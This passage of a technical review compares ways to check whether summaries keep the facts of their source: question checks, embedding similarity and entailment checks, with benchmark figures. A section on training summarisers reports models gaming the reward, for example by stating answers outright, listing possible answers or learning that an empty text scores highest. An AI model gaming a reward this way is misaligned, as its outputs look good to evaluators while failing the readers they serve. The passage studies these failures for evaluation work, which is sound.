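The rule is strict, so the models look worse than they would if facts were counted individually. A model that kept each of four propositions with a probability of 0.90, independently of the others, would keep all four in only 66% of cases. In 991 cases that all four Gemma 4 models failed, the largest model lost only one proposition in 61.0% and the smallest in 15.8%. The judge's errors also add up across propositions. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 93% of 300 decisions. If it wrongly rejected 7% of surviving propositions, a short text that kept all four would pass only 75% of the time, but Man and colleagues don't report how many of the disagreements were wrong rejections. Both proprietary models are small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

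Doubling the limit on the number of sentences helped the better models. Gemma's result rose from 57.6% to 71.4% in the parallel cases and from 71.2% to 85.9% in the conditional ones. The higher limit did little for some programs built specially for compression. BRIEF-Pro, which rewrites the text, rose only from 0.2% to 1.4% in the imbalanced cases, although it rose from 19.9% to 63.9% in the conditional ones. BRIEF-Pro tended to keep one view and drop the others entirely. EXIT, which selects sentences, more often kept pieces of several views but left them incomplete.

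Man and colleagues also divided each model's result by the computing power it used. Within each model family, this ratio was highest for models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but these models kept everything in fewer than 30% of cases. These losses are therefore most likely when compression uses little computing power.

### Does answer accuracy hide the loss?

Man and colleagues argue that question-answering tests underestimate how often facts are lost or changed, because a reader model can answer correctly from an unfaithful text. Their pilot study seems to contradict this. They had GPT-5.2 answer each of 200 questions from the parallel cases separately from the full source, from a short text that kept every proposition, and from one that did not. Each question had two valid answers, and the model had to give both.

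| Text | Found answer 1 | Found answer 2 | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full source | 98.0% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Short, everything kept | 97.5% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Short, something lost | 40.0% | 27.0% | 11.5% |

Accuracy was more than 80 points lower on the unfaithful texts, so in this experiment the answers exposed most of the losses. But the conditions made losses unusually easy to detect. The names were invented, so memory was no help, and each question required exactly the evidence that the short text was supposed to keep. The unfaithful texts came from all seventeen systems tested, several of which lost nearly everything, so probably few of these texts were almost faithful.

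The scoring rule also affected how many unfaithful texts passed. Of the 200 unfaithful texts, 80 led to the first answer and 54 to the second, including 23 that led to both. Requiring both answers passed only those 23 (11.5%), whereas accepting either would have passed 111 (55.5%). Most question sets have one expected answer per question, so they would never reveal that the source supports another. The pilot shows that answers can expose a loss when the questions target it, which is compatible with the claim that ordinary question sets often miss such losses.

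A summary can lose a fact and still pass even a targeted question. In the Midnight Spotlight case, Gemma 4 31B kept both states and both counties but left out that one series is a drama and the other a documentary. Its summary describes a single series with two conflicting settings. A reader model can still list both counties from it, so the summary can pass. Three other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, made the same mistake, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the two series separate. The mistake doesn't matter to someone who wants a list of possible counties, but someone who has watched the drama can't tell which county is the right one.

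### Making false passes less likely

Using invented names is the most direct way to keep a model from answering from memory. KEEP-Bench replaces names consistently in the question, the answer and every paragraph, but only in the parallel and conditional cases. The imbalanced cases use real web pages, and a model may well give the EU's 14-day withdrawal period correctly even if the text omits it. Checking the shortened text directly matters most in those cases. Other details can also reveal the original. In one case, an invented country's election results came out on 16 May 2014 for 543 elected seats, which fits India's general election. The invented party has 175 seats in one version and 210 in the other. Neither was the winner's real total, so identifying the election wouldn't give a model the answer. A developer who changed only the names would not have this protection, and invented names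 don't prevent guessing either.

*Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) describes making one fill-in-the-blank question from each sentence of a human-written summary. The blank hides the answer, but the rest of the sentence can still suggest it. In "The syrup contains ___ the dose on the label", for example, "twice" is an easy guess.

Masking can also test whether the reader model gets its answer from the summary. If someone deletes "L47" from Summary B and the reader model still answers "L47", the answer came from somewhere else. This test takes an extra model call for each question, and it works only if every mention of the fact is gone, including paraphrases.

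Questions whose correct answer is "no" expose a reader that leans towards "yes", provided that they are scored separately from questions whose correct answer is "yes". A reader that always answers "yes" gets 1.00 on the "yes" questions and 0.00 on the "no" questions. The average of 0.50 looks only mediocre, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses the lower of the two accuracies as its baseline. "Did Tilbrook recall any tablets?" is a useless "no" question, because a reader will probably answer "no" from any summary that doesn't mention tablets. "Is a bottle from batch L46 faulty?" is much better. A reader answers "no" from the notice but "yes" or nothing from Summary C, so the question catches the missing condition. Someone could write such a question for every "only", "unless" and "except" in a source, but some conditions have no signal word.

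### Subtracting what the reader can answer without the text

Another remedy is to ask the same questions with no text and correct the score:

share supplied by the summary = (accuracy with the summary − accuracy with no text) ÷ (accuracy with the source − accuracy with no text)

Suppose a reader model answers 95% of the questions correctly from the source, 80% from the summary and 35% with no text. The source adds 60 percentage points and the summary adds 45, so the summary supplies 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, of what the source adds. Dividing 80 by 95 would give 84%, which overstates the summary's contribution by counting answers the model could give without it.

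Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between judges, makes a similar correction for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that, for 21 language models used as judges, raw agreement with the human labels on one benchmark was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa.

*Thinking as Compression* (2026) shows the effect on compressed texts. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average share of exactly correct answers on four question-answering datasets. The paper introduces TaC-C, a method that uses the question, unlike LLMLingua-2. A reasoning model reads the question and the source, then writes short notes that replace the source.

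| Text given to the reader | Correct answers | Divided by the full-text result | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| LLMLingua-2, 8× | 21.0% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| LLMLingua-2, 4× | 30.3% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Full text | 43.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TaC-C, 8× | 57.2% | 1.31 | 1.47 |

LLMLingua-2 at 8× seems to keep almost half of the useful information before the correction, but less than a quarter after it. The corrected share can exceed 100%, as the 147% in the last row shows, because notes can save the reader some work. It measures how much a text helps a particular reader, so it is only an indirect measure of how many facts survive.

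The baseline is hard to measure. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* scored 83.7% with no text and zero with irrelevant text, but an instruction to answer only from the text makes no sense when there is no text. Subtracting 83.7% would remove correct answers that came from the summary if the model follows that instruction in the real test, while subtracting zero would leave the false passes in if it doesn't. The fairest baseline is probably a text on the same topic that lacks the answers, such as the document's title, given with the same instructions as in the real test.

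The correction is also unstable when the reader already knows most of the answers. If the reader's accuracy on twenty questions is 0.90 without any text and 0.95 with the source, a single question changes the corrected share from 0 to 1. A developer can instead drop the questions that the reader answers correctly without any text, as *EffComp* (2026) does with its training examples. But this filter would remove the question of who won a famous court case, which a summary of the case should still state. Some false passes also remain. Joren and colleagues found many correct answers from insufficient texts even after removing the questions that a model could answer from memory.

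### False failures

A summary can also fail the check although it kept the fact. The scoring program may reject a correct paraphrase, such as "double dose" for "twice the dose", because the wording differs from the expected answer. Joren and colleagues found cases in which the answer key contradicted the source, and others in which the model had all the information but failed to combine it. In the pilot study for KEEP-Bench, GPT-5.2 failed to give both answers for 12 of the 200 full sources and for 8 of the 200 short texts that had kept everything. A few percentage points of apparent loss can therefore come from the model answering the questions alone, which is a good reason to measure its accuracy on the source as well.

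### Training a summariser on the check

False passes become more serious when a developer uses the check as a training reward, because the model learns whatever raises the score. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019) combined a reward for answerable questions with terms for adequacy, fluency and length. That system could only select parts of the source, which limited the ways it could exploit the reward. A model that writes freely has more ways to do so. For example, the compression model by Zakazov and colleagues learned to list possible answers.

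*Thinking as Compression* provides the clearest numbers. Its training normally gives zero reward to notes that take a shortcut, such as stating the answer outright. Without this rule, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 51.8% to 61.7%, while the share of notes flagged for shortcuts rose from 0.9% to 71.7%. The notes stayed at roughly a tenth of the source's length, so accuracy and length alone would have shown a clear improvement. However, the model was given the question, which a summariser normally isn't.

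A reward can also narrow what a summary covers without making any of it false. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarise user information from several sources. When the reward was the probability that another model assigned to the correct prediction about a user, the summaries concentrated on the user's activities and included little from the other sources. This observation comes from reading the summaries, and the paper gives no count.

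The formula in *EffComp* shows why questions that need no text are especially harmful in training. If τ is the fraction of the text that remains and α is the weight of accuracy, the reward is:

for a correct answer: α + (1 − α) × (1 − τ)

for a wrong answer: −(1 − α) × (1 − τ)

With α at 0.8, a correct answer from a quarter of the text receives a reward of 0.95. If the target model can answer correctly without the text, an empty text receives 1.00, the highest possible reward. Training on such questions would teach the compressor to delete everything.

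None of these experiments trained a summariser on a fixed list of questions and then tested it on new questions about the same documents. The closest evidence is from Yao and colleagues, who found that texts shortened for one known question were little or no better for answering later questions than texts shortened by random deletion. A summariser that had learned the ten questions about recalls could write: "Tilbrook, cough syrup, 12,000, 3 March, double dose, L47, lab check, no injuries, 30 April, Ireland, Denmark." These 17 words would probably score 10/10, since a reader model could match each item to its question, but a parent wouldn't know what to do with them.

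Using new questions for each test makes this harder, especially if a different model writes them, but it doesn't help with facts that both models tend to overlook. If the questions never cover conditions, for example, the summariser can drop "only batch L47" every time without lowering its score.

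## How do question checks compare with embedding similarity?

Embedding similarity compares two texts directly, so unlike a question check, it doesn't depend on which facts the questions cover. It also takes much less compute. But it gives only a single score for how similar the texts are, and a summary can score high and still get a number wrong.

### Whole texts and single words

The simpler method calculates the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, or vectors, of the two whole texts:

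cosine(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a.

Suppose a vector had ten numbers, one for each subject in the recall notice, with 1 for a subject the text mentions and 0 for one it doesn't. The notice's vector would have ten ones, and Summary A's would have four. Their dot product is 4 and their lengths are √10 and √4, so the cosine is 4 ÷ (3.16 × 2), or 0.63. Summary B mentions eight subjects, so its cosine would be 0.89 whether its bottle count is right or wrong. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear meanings. A wrong bottle count changes them, but usually not by much.

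The second method, introduced in *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), compares texts token by token. A model gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it. A program then finds the most similar token in the other text and averages these best cosines:

recall = sum of the best cosines for all reference tokens ÷ number of reference tokens

precision = sum of the best cosines for all summary tokens ÷ number of summary tokens

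The F1 score combines the two in the usual way.

The reference is normally written by a person, but a developer can use the source instead. If the reference is "Tilbrook recalled 12,000 bottles" and the summary is "Tilbrook recalled 20,000 bottles", the cosines of the four matched words might be 0.98, 0.97, 0.85 and 0.96. Their average is 0.94, which is also the precision, recall and F1. If the same wrong number were the only imperfect match in a 50-word summary, the average would be 0.997.

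Even unrelated sentences score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average score, b, of a million random sentence pairs and offered a rescaled version, (score − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b were 0.80, a score of 0.94 would become 0.70. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order.

### Numbers, names and "not"

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, the vector for "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to an answer with a 20% stake than to one with 5%. On average, the models chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers, the average was 50.0%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the better models, scored just 53.3% on numbers with a comma, such as 3,035. This task is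 harder than telling 20,000 from 12,000, because the model also has to place each number above or below a limit.

Embedding models did slightly better in a more direct test. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) checked whether 24 models rate closer quantities as more similar. On average, the models ordered 68% of pairs correctly, and the best model ordered 75% correctly. Two popular models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, probably because of the shared ".5". Newer and larger models weren't clearly better. Similarity seems to depend more on the digits than on the quantity, so a model could rate "12,000" as more similar to "20,000" than to "twelve thousand".

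Negation causes similar problems. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. The negation scored closer to the original in eight of nine models, and the two tied in the ninth. This example is worse than average. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases, and the negation scored at least as high in the other 23%.

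A "not" can have even less effect in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two versions of a long sentence about grants differed only in the words "very well" and had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one version raised the cosine to 0.98. Cosines for short phrases also vary widely between models. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports cosines of 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97 from three models for "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", so a cut-off that works for one model may be useless for another.

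Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a working safety check that used cosine similarity to test whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, above the cut-off of 0.60. Changed quantities were among the worst cases. A faithful rewording scored higher than a text with a changed quantity in only 16% of comparisons in one set of texts and 7% in another.

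Embedding similarity can score a reversal of meaning above a faithful rewording because the reversal often changes one word, while the rewording changes most of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest models gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The vectors of good models therefore contain some information about meaning, but differences in wording outweigh it in ordinary use. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind and a single annotator.

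*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that better training can bring large gains on negation tests with little change on general ones. However, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that training models to notice small changes of meaning makes them less reliable at searching new kinds of text.

Changing names can affect the similarity score much more than changing numbers. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, replaced the people and countries in film summaries with random others. The average cosine similarity between the resulting versions was between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the model. A summary that named the wrong company throughout might therefore score noticeably lower. But a low score doesn't reliably indicate an error. In one example, a man feeds an injured bird. Of 14 models,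 13 rated this story closer to one in which the same man eats the bird than to a paraphrase in which the man has a different name.

Swapping two names in a sentence can change its meaning while keeping the same words. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on such pairs, for example flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of comparisons in which a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one. BERTScore's AUC was 0.69 on the swapped pairs, which is closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to a perfect 1. The best older metric reached 0.65 on the same pairs, and BERTScore reached 0.76 on ordinary question pairs.

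### Shared information or shared topic?

In *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2021) asked whether similarity metrics measure shared information or only a shared topic. In their example, "Nadal lost to Federer" and "Federer and Nadal's match was close" both resemble "Federer beat Nadal yesterday", but only the first reports the same result.

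ROUGE and BERTScore both pair words in a summary with words in a human-written reference. For the TAC 2008 summaries, experts had already marked which phrases express the same information, as part of the Pyramid method. Deutsch and Roth used these marks to calculate how much of each score came from word pairs inside matching phrases. The average was 25% for ROUGE and 15% for BERTScore. It was 42% for the question-based QAEval, which pairs an expected answer with the answer found in the summary.

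A second analysis sorted the word pairs by grammar. Nouns, names and other topic words accounted for 57.9% of BERTScore, and function words such as "the" for 32.4%. Matches of a verb together with its subject or object, which show who did what, accounted for 0.9%, compared with 3.2% on CNN/DailyMail.

Both analyses put BERTScore at somewhat of a disadvantage. It pairs every word with a word in the other text, and even poor matches add to the total, which lowers the share from good matches. The grammatical definition of information is also narrow, as Deutsch and Roth acknowledge, since it misses the nationality in "the Turkish journalist". They also helped create QAEval, and they call their evidence in its favour preliminary. In 36% of summaries, at most a quarter of QAEval's score came from matching information.

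QAEval did not agree better with the experts overall, either. Its correlation with Pyramid scores for single summaries was 0.57, compared with 0.59 for BERTScore. Topic words can apparently be enough to rank these summaries. When Deutsch and Roth restricted ROUGE to noun phrases, its correlation with human ratings of whole systems fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. The systems in TAC 2008 were extractive, so a summary on the right topic usually had its facts right too, but this no longer holds when a model rewords the source.

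Later tests support the concern. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to put a factual error into every sentence of a set of summaries by changing a few words, and BERTScore hardly fell. In *MedMeta* (2026), six model set-ups wrote medical conclusions from either correct or negated study material. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average BERTScore was 0.855 with the correct material and 0.845 with the negated. Four of the other five set-ups scored slightly higher with the negated material.

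Question checks have been better than embedding similarity at finding errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUE, a 2022 comparison on 11 collections of texts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Question checks and entailment checks did much better there than BERTScore, which measures embedding similarity. In *PlainQAFact* (2025), a question-based check of plain-language medical summaries had an AUC of 0.90 at detecting errors made by a program that replaced medical terms with wrong ones.

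### Length, omissions and alterations

A short summary can't closely resemble a long source, even if every word in it is correct. BERTScore's formulas show this, because recall divides by the number of words in the source. Suppose each word in a correct summary has one exact counterpart in the 200-word recall notice and scores 1, while the best match for every other word in the notice scores 0.5. The summary's recall is then 0.5 plus half its length fraction.

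| Summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
| Summary B with the correct number | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.769 |
| Summary B without the number | 1.000 | 0.623 | 0.767 |
| Summary B as written (20,000) | 0.990 | 0.623 | 0.764 |
| Summary C | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.857 |

The wrong number lowers Summary B's score by only 0.005, even though it counts here as a complete mismatch. The difference in length between the two summaries lowers Summary A's score by more than ten times as much. Any cut-off high enough to reject Summary B would therefore also reject Summary A, which has no errors.

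Leaving the number out and getting it wrong produce almost the same F1. Of these two errors, only the wrong number lowers precision, but so would correctly replacing the notice's "twice" with "double". An editor can't tell from the scores alone whether to add a fact, correct one or leave the summary as it is. A question check returns "unanswerable" if the number is missing and "20,000" if it is wrong.

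Whole-text cosine similarity has the same weakness. In the ten-number example, Summary A scores 0.63 rather than 1 only because it leaves out six subjects, and the score doesn't show which six. Comparing summaries of equal length removes much of the length effect, as does comparing each summary sentence with the closest source sentence, but neither method makes a wrong number easier to detect.

### When is the cheaper method enough?

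Embedding similarity takes very little compute. In 2019, BERTScore processed 192.5 sentence pairs per second on one graphics card, so 10,000 pairs would take less than a minute. A question check with ten questions, asked one at a time, needs at least 11 language model calls per summary, or 110,000 calls for 10,000 summaries. Mastra's version, with three calls per summary, would need 30,000. With whole-text cosine, a developer can also store the source's vector and reuse it for each new summary.

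Embedding scores are also repeatable, because the same model gives the same text practically the same vector each time, while a language model may write different questions in every run. Embeddings also recognise paraphrases that word counts miss. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", two older metrics scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to avoid this error. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, note that BERTScore has outperformed word-overlap metrics in many studies.

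Embeddings are useful inside a question check such as LongSumEval, where they can match "double dose" with "twice the dose". But they may also match 12,000 with 20,000, so it is safer to compare numbers, dates and codes exactly and use embeddings only for other phrases.

Embedding similarity is enough on its own when only the topic matters, such as when finding summaries attached to the wrong document or near-duplicates in a large archive. It can also help a developer compare extractive systems at a fixed length, since copied sentences rarely contain altered facts and averaging over many documents removes much of the noise. For summaries in a model's own words, a very low score is a good reason to look more closely, but the question check is still needed when the score is high.

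To test a cut-off before relying on it, a developer can take some correct summaries, change one number or add one "not" in each, and score the originals, the altered versions and some correct paraphrases. If the altered versions score as high as the paraphrases, the method can't catch a wrong dose or batch number.

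## How do question checks compare with entailment checks?

In an entailment check, a model judges directly whether the source supports a statement in the summary, contradicts it or does neither. This avoids vague questions and the need to compare differently worded answers, which are two weaknesses of question checks. The hard parts are deciding how to split the texts and how to combine many verdicts into one score.

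### Splitting, testing and combining

The simplest entailment check gives the model the whole source and the whole summary at once. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the document doesn't support the last of three summary sentences, but the model still gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entails the whole summary. Entailment models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, so long texts are unlike their training data.

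SummaC, the method that Laban and colleagues developed, has three steps:

1. A program splits the source and the summary into sentences.
2. For every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence, an entailment model estimates the probability that the first entails the second.
3. The program keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages these values.

In the example, the highest probabilities were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would be 0.985. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence, so one mistaken value affects the score less.

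Summary B has four sentences, and only the first contains an error. If the model gives that sentence 0.03 and the others 0.96 each, the average is 0.73. If the program splits the summary into its eight atomic facts instead, the average is 0.84. The finer split shows which fact is wrong, but the error has less effect on the average.

Using the lowest value instead of the average gives 0.03 in both cases, so the error stays visible. But one false alarm is then enough to fail a correct summary. If the model wrongly rejected 5% of correct facts, independently of each other, a correct summary with eight facts would fail 34% of the time.

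Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, chose a strict rule of this kind. In their method, HallDetect, a language model splits the summary into atomic claims, and a much smaller entailment model tests each claim against up to 31 passages: the whole source, its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. The score for each claim is:

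claim score = highest probability of entailment in any passage − highest probability of contradiction in any passage

HallDetect flags the summary if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise, it subtracts the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1 and compares the result with a cut-off, which was 0.5 in the tests.

The claim that Tilbrook recalled 20,000 bottles would score close to −1, because no passage supports it and one contradicts it. An invented fine is harder to catch, because the notice neither supports nor contradicts it. Its score would be close to zero, so a tiny difference could decide the result. Suppose Summary B had the right number and an added sentence about a fine, and the eight correct claims scored 0.95 each. HallDetect would flag the summary if the claim about the fine scored −0.01, but would pass it with a final score of 0.43 if that claim scored +0.01.

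### Reversing the roles

An entailment check tests consistency when the source is the premise. To test coverage, a developer makes the summary the premise and each important fact from the source a hypothesis. The table shows the results an accurate model would give for the recall notice.

| Statement to test | Taken from | Tested against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilbrook recalled 20,000 bottles. | Summary B | the notice | contradiction: altered fact |
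| Tilbrook recalled 12,000 bottles. | the notice | Summary B | contradiction: altered fact |
| Each of the nine facts in Summary C | Summary C | the notice | entailment: consistent |
| Only bottles from batch L47 are faulty. | the notice | Summary C | neither: omission |

Both directions catch Summary B's wrong number, but only the reversed check reveals Summary C's omission. The reversed check also gives the same coverage scores as the source questions, 7/10 for Summary B and 9/10 for Summary C. The two methods would therefore be interchangeable with perfect models, and the choice between them depends on the mistakes real models make. KEEP-Bench uses a reversed check, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, to test whether each proposition survives.

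### From FactCC to MiniCheck

Early entailment models were barely better than guessing at detecting factual errors in summaries. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) tested one model trained on general entailment data and another trained on fact-checking data. Their balanced accuracy on sentences from news summaries was 51.5% and 52.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

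Kryściński and colleagues then generated about a million training examples from news articles. For correct examples, they used original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. For incorrect ones, they added or removed a "not", or swapped names, numbers or pronouns. FactCC, the model trained on these examples, reached 74.2%.

FactCC compares each summary sentence with the whole article. Kryściński and colleagues argue that comparing it with single source sentences isn't enough, because a summary sentence may combine several parts of the source and a source sentence may contain a pronoun whose meaning depends on an earlier sentence.

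Artificial errors were a poor substitute for real ones. FactCC scored 75.9% on its own developers' dataset but no more than 63.1% on any of the other five in Laban and colleagues' collection. The swapped numbers in its training examples also came from elsewhere in the same article, so FactCC was trained more on errors like giving the refund deadline as the recall date than on numbers like 20,000 that appear nowhere in the source.

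SummaC followed in 2021 and showed that splitting the texts could make ordinary entailment models useful. One model's balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% with whole texts to 73.5% when it compared each summary sentence with two source sentences at a time. Splitting mattered less for a model with additional training on pairs of Wikipedia claims and evidence, which improved only from 72.1% to 74.7%. The standard version of SummaC scored 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for QuestEval and 58.7% for FEQA. QAFactEval, a later question check, scored slightly higher than entailment checks, and combining it with an entailment metric worked better still.

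*TRUE* (2022), the comparison in which BERTScore did poorly, tests 12 metrics on 11 datasets, which cover dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking as well as summaries. It rates each metric by AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the share of comparisons in which an inconsistent text gets a worse score than a consistent one. The first column of figures leaves out two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data. The second is the average over the five summary datasets alone.

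| Method | Nine datasets | Five summary datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Large entailment model, whole texts | 0.815 | 0.827 |
| SummaC (maximum and average) | 0.814 | 0.802 |
| Q² (questions) | 0.807 | 0.779 |
| QuestEval (questions) | 0.714 | 0.680 |
| FactCC | 0.667 | 0.706 |
| Average of the first three | 0.860 | 0.846 |

Across all nine datasets, the best question check, Q², did almost as well as the best entailment checks. On summaries alone, the large entailment model was clearly ahead, mainly because it handled rewording better. On the XSum summaries from QAGS, the entailment model scored 0.838 and Q² scored 0.709. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, which are less reworded, Q² was slightly better, at 0.835 compared with 0.821. Q² also uses an entailment model to compare its answers, so it is partly an entailment check itself.

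Averaging the three methods gave the best result because they often make different mistakes. In 85% of the cases where the average corrected at least one wrong verdict, only one of the three methods had been wrong. Some apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Of 80 texts that all three methods seemed to misjudge, 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 of 100 texts chosen at random.

Two later metrics are AlignScore (2023), which uses a single alignment function to measure how well a source supports a text, and MiniCheck (2024), a compact model trained to check statements against a document. Oukelmoun and colleagues call MiniCheck the system most comparable to theirs and say that testing against it is the most important next experiment. Karkehabadi and colleagues wanted to include AlignScore in their 2026 comparison but had to use a substitute. Neither paper therefore shows how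 these specialised models compare with newer methods.

### Asking a language model directly

A developer can also give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether the summary is faithful to the source. How well this works depends heavily on the model.

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on an ordinary gaming computer. When these models judged CNN/DailyMail summaries directly, their F1 scores for finding inconsistent ones were between 0.32 and 0.59. When the same models only extracted claims and HallDetect's entailment model checked them, F1 was between 0.73 and 0.77. An entailment check of the whole text scored 0.64.

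These results are less impressive than they look. By *TRUE*'s labels, about 52% of these summaries are inconsistent, so a program that flagged every summary would have an F1 of 0.68. HallDetect found nearly all the inconsistent summaries, but around 40% of its warnings were false. On dialogue summaries, its best F1 was 0.36, and more than three-quarters of its warnings were false.

Much larger models make better judges. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of reasoning about long documents, three such models agreed with human labels for factual consistency at similar rates.

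| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 0.77 | $0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 0.79 | $0.032 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.3% | 0.78 | $0.032 |

The human annotators had a majority agreement rate of 91.8%, so their labels may limit how much higher a judge can score. Deciding whether a document supports a statement is the same basic task as checking a summary's faithfulness, although these judgements weren't about summaries.

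Splitting the summary into separate points also helps when the judge is a small model. Malin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rate summaries of dialogues. Its ratings of whole summaries had a correlation of only 0.16 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.47 when the model rated each point separately and a program averaged the results, and 0.58 when the model gave a yes/no verdict on each point and the program adjusted the score for the model's confidence. The human raters had also worked point by point, which may have favoured the two methods that did the same.

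A larger model may not need this help, since Nguyen and colleagues found that Linkbricks's plain ratings of single summaries agreed with human judgments better than its question-based checks did.

### Three ways to find missing facts

In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) compared entailment checks, question checks and direct judgement as ways to find missing facts. They tested answers to users' queries instead of summaries, but the task is much the same. Each method takes source passages and an answer, then lists the relevant facts that the answer covers and those it misses. The score is the share of these facts that the answer covers.

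In the entailment method, a language model splits the passages and the answer into atomic facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It rates each source fact's relevance to the query from 1 to 5, and a program drops facts rated below 3.5. The model then tests pairs of facts for entailment. A source fact counts as covered if a fact in the answer entails it, either directly or through a chain of other facts. Facts that entail each other count as one. The method also lists the smallest set of facts that would make the answer complete, which is convenient for an editor.

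In the question method, the model writes questions about the passages and the answer, removes duplicate and irrelevant ones, and answers the remaining questions from each text. It then compares only answers to the same question. In the direct method, the model receives the query, the passages and the answer together and lists the covered and missing facts.

Dejl and colleagues tested each method with five openly available language models on two datasets. The first contains pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages and 1,200 answers, which people had labelled as including information from both passages, one or neither. The second contains 500 facts, each with an invented alternative and artificial passages that support one or the other. A method did well if its scores fitted the labels. For example, an answer based on one of two contradictory passages should score above 0 but below 1.

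The question method and the direct method both did significantly better than entailment with all five models on both datasets. On the Wikipedia passages, the direct method was significantly better than the question method with four models. On the artificial passages, the question method was better with three models and the direct method with one. The best average match with the labels was 0.85 for the direct method and 0.81 for the question method.

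The question method was much less sensitive to the choice of model. The standard deviation of its average results across the five models was 0.009, compared with 0.044 for the direct method. This is useful for a developer who can't test several models first.

One manual check used 50 answers from the Wikipedia dataset and the best language model for each method. The annotators didn't know which method had produced which list. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals.

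| Method | Fully correct outputs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 48% | 35% to 61% |
| Questions | 66% | 52% to 78% |
| Direct | 88% | 76% to 94% |

An output counted as incorrect if it had even one wrong, missing or duplicate fact, so the share of correct individual facts was presumably higher than the share of correct outputs. The intervals for entailment and questions overlap, but the larger automatic test found a difference in the same direction.

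Dejl and colleagues used general language models for the entailment step as well, because they expected them to handle complex statements better than specialised entailment models. The results therefore don't show that a specialised model would do worse than question checks. Both datasets also consist of conflicting passages, which are unusual sources for a summary.

#### Why isolated facts cause mistakes

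The entailment method's most common mistake was to list a covered fact as missing or a missing fact as covered. Dejl and colleagues think this happened because the model compared atomic facts without their context.

Suppose the recall notice contains the fact "The double dose affects only batch L47." Summary B contains the facts "The bottles contain twice the dose on the label" and "Only bottles from batch L47 are faulty." Neither fact alone entails the one from the notice, because the double dose is in the first and the batch is in the second. A model that compares one pair of facts at a time may therefore report an omission, while a reader model given all of Summary B can easily answer "Which batch has the double dose?"

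A mistake can spread through a chain of entailments. If the model wrongly labels one source fact as entailing another, a summary that contains the first fact also gets credit for the second and for anything the second entails.

Giving the model more context would help, but the method already needs many comparisons. With r facts in the answer and s in the source, the number is:

comparisons = 2 × r × s + s × (s − 1)

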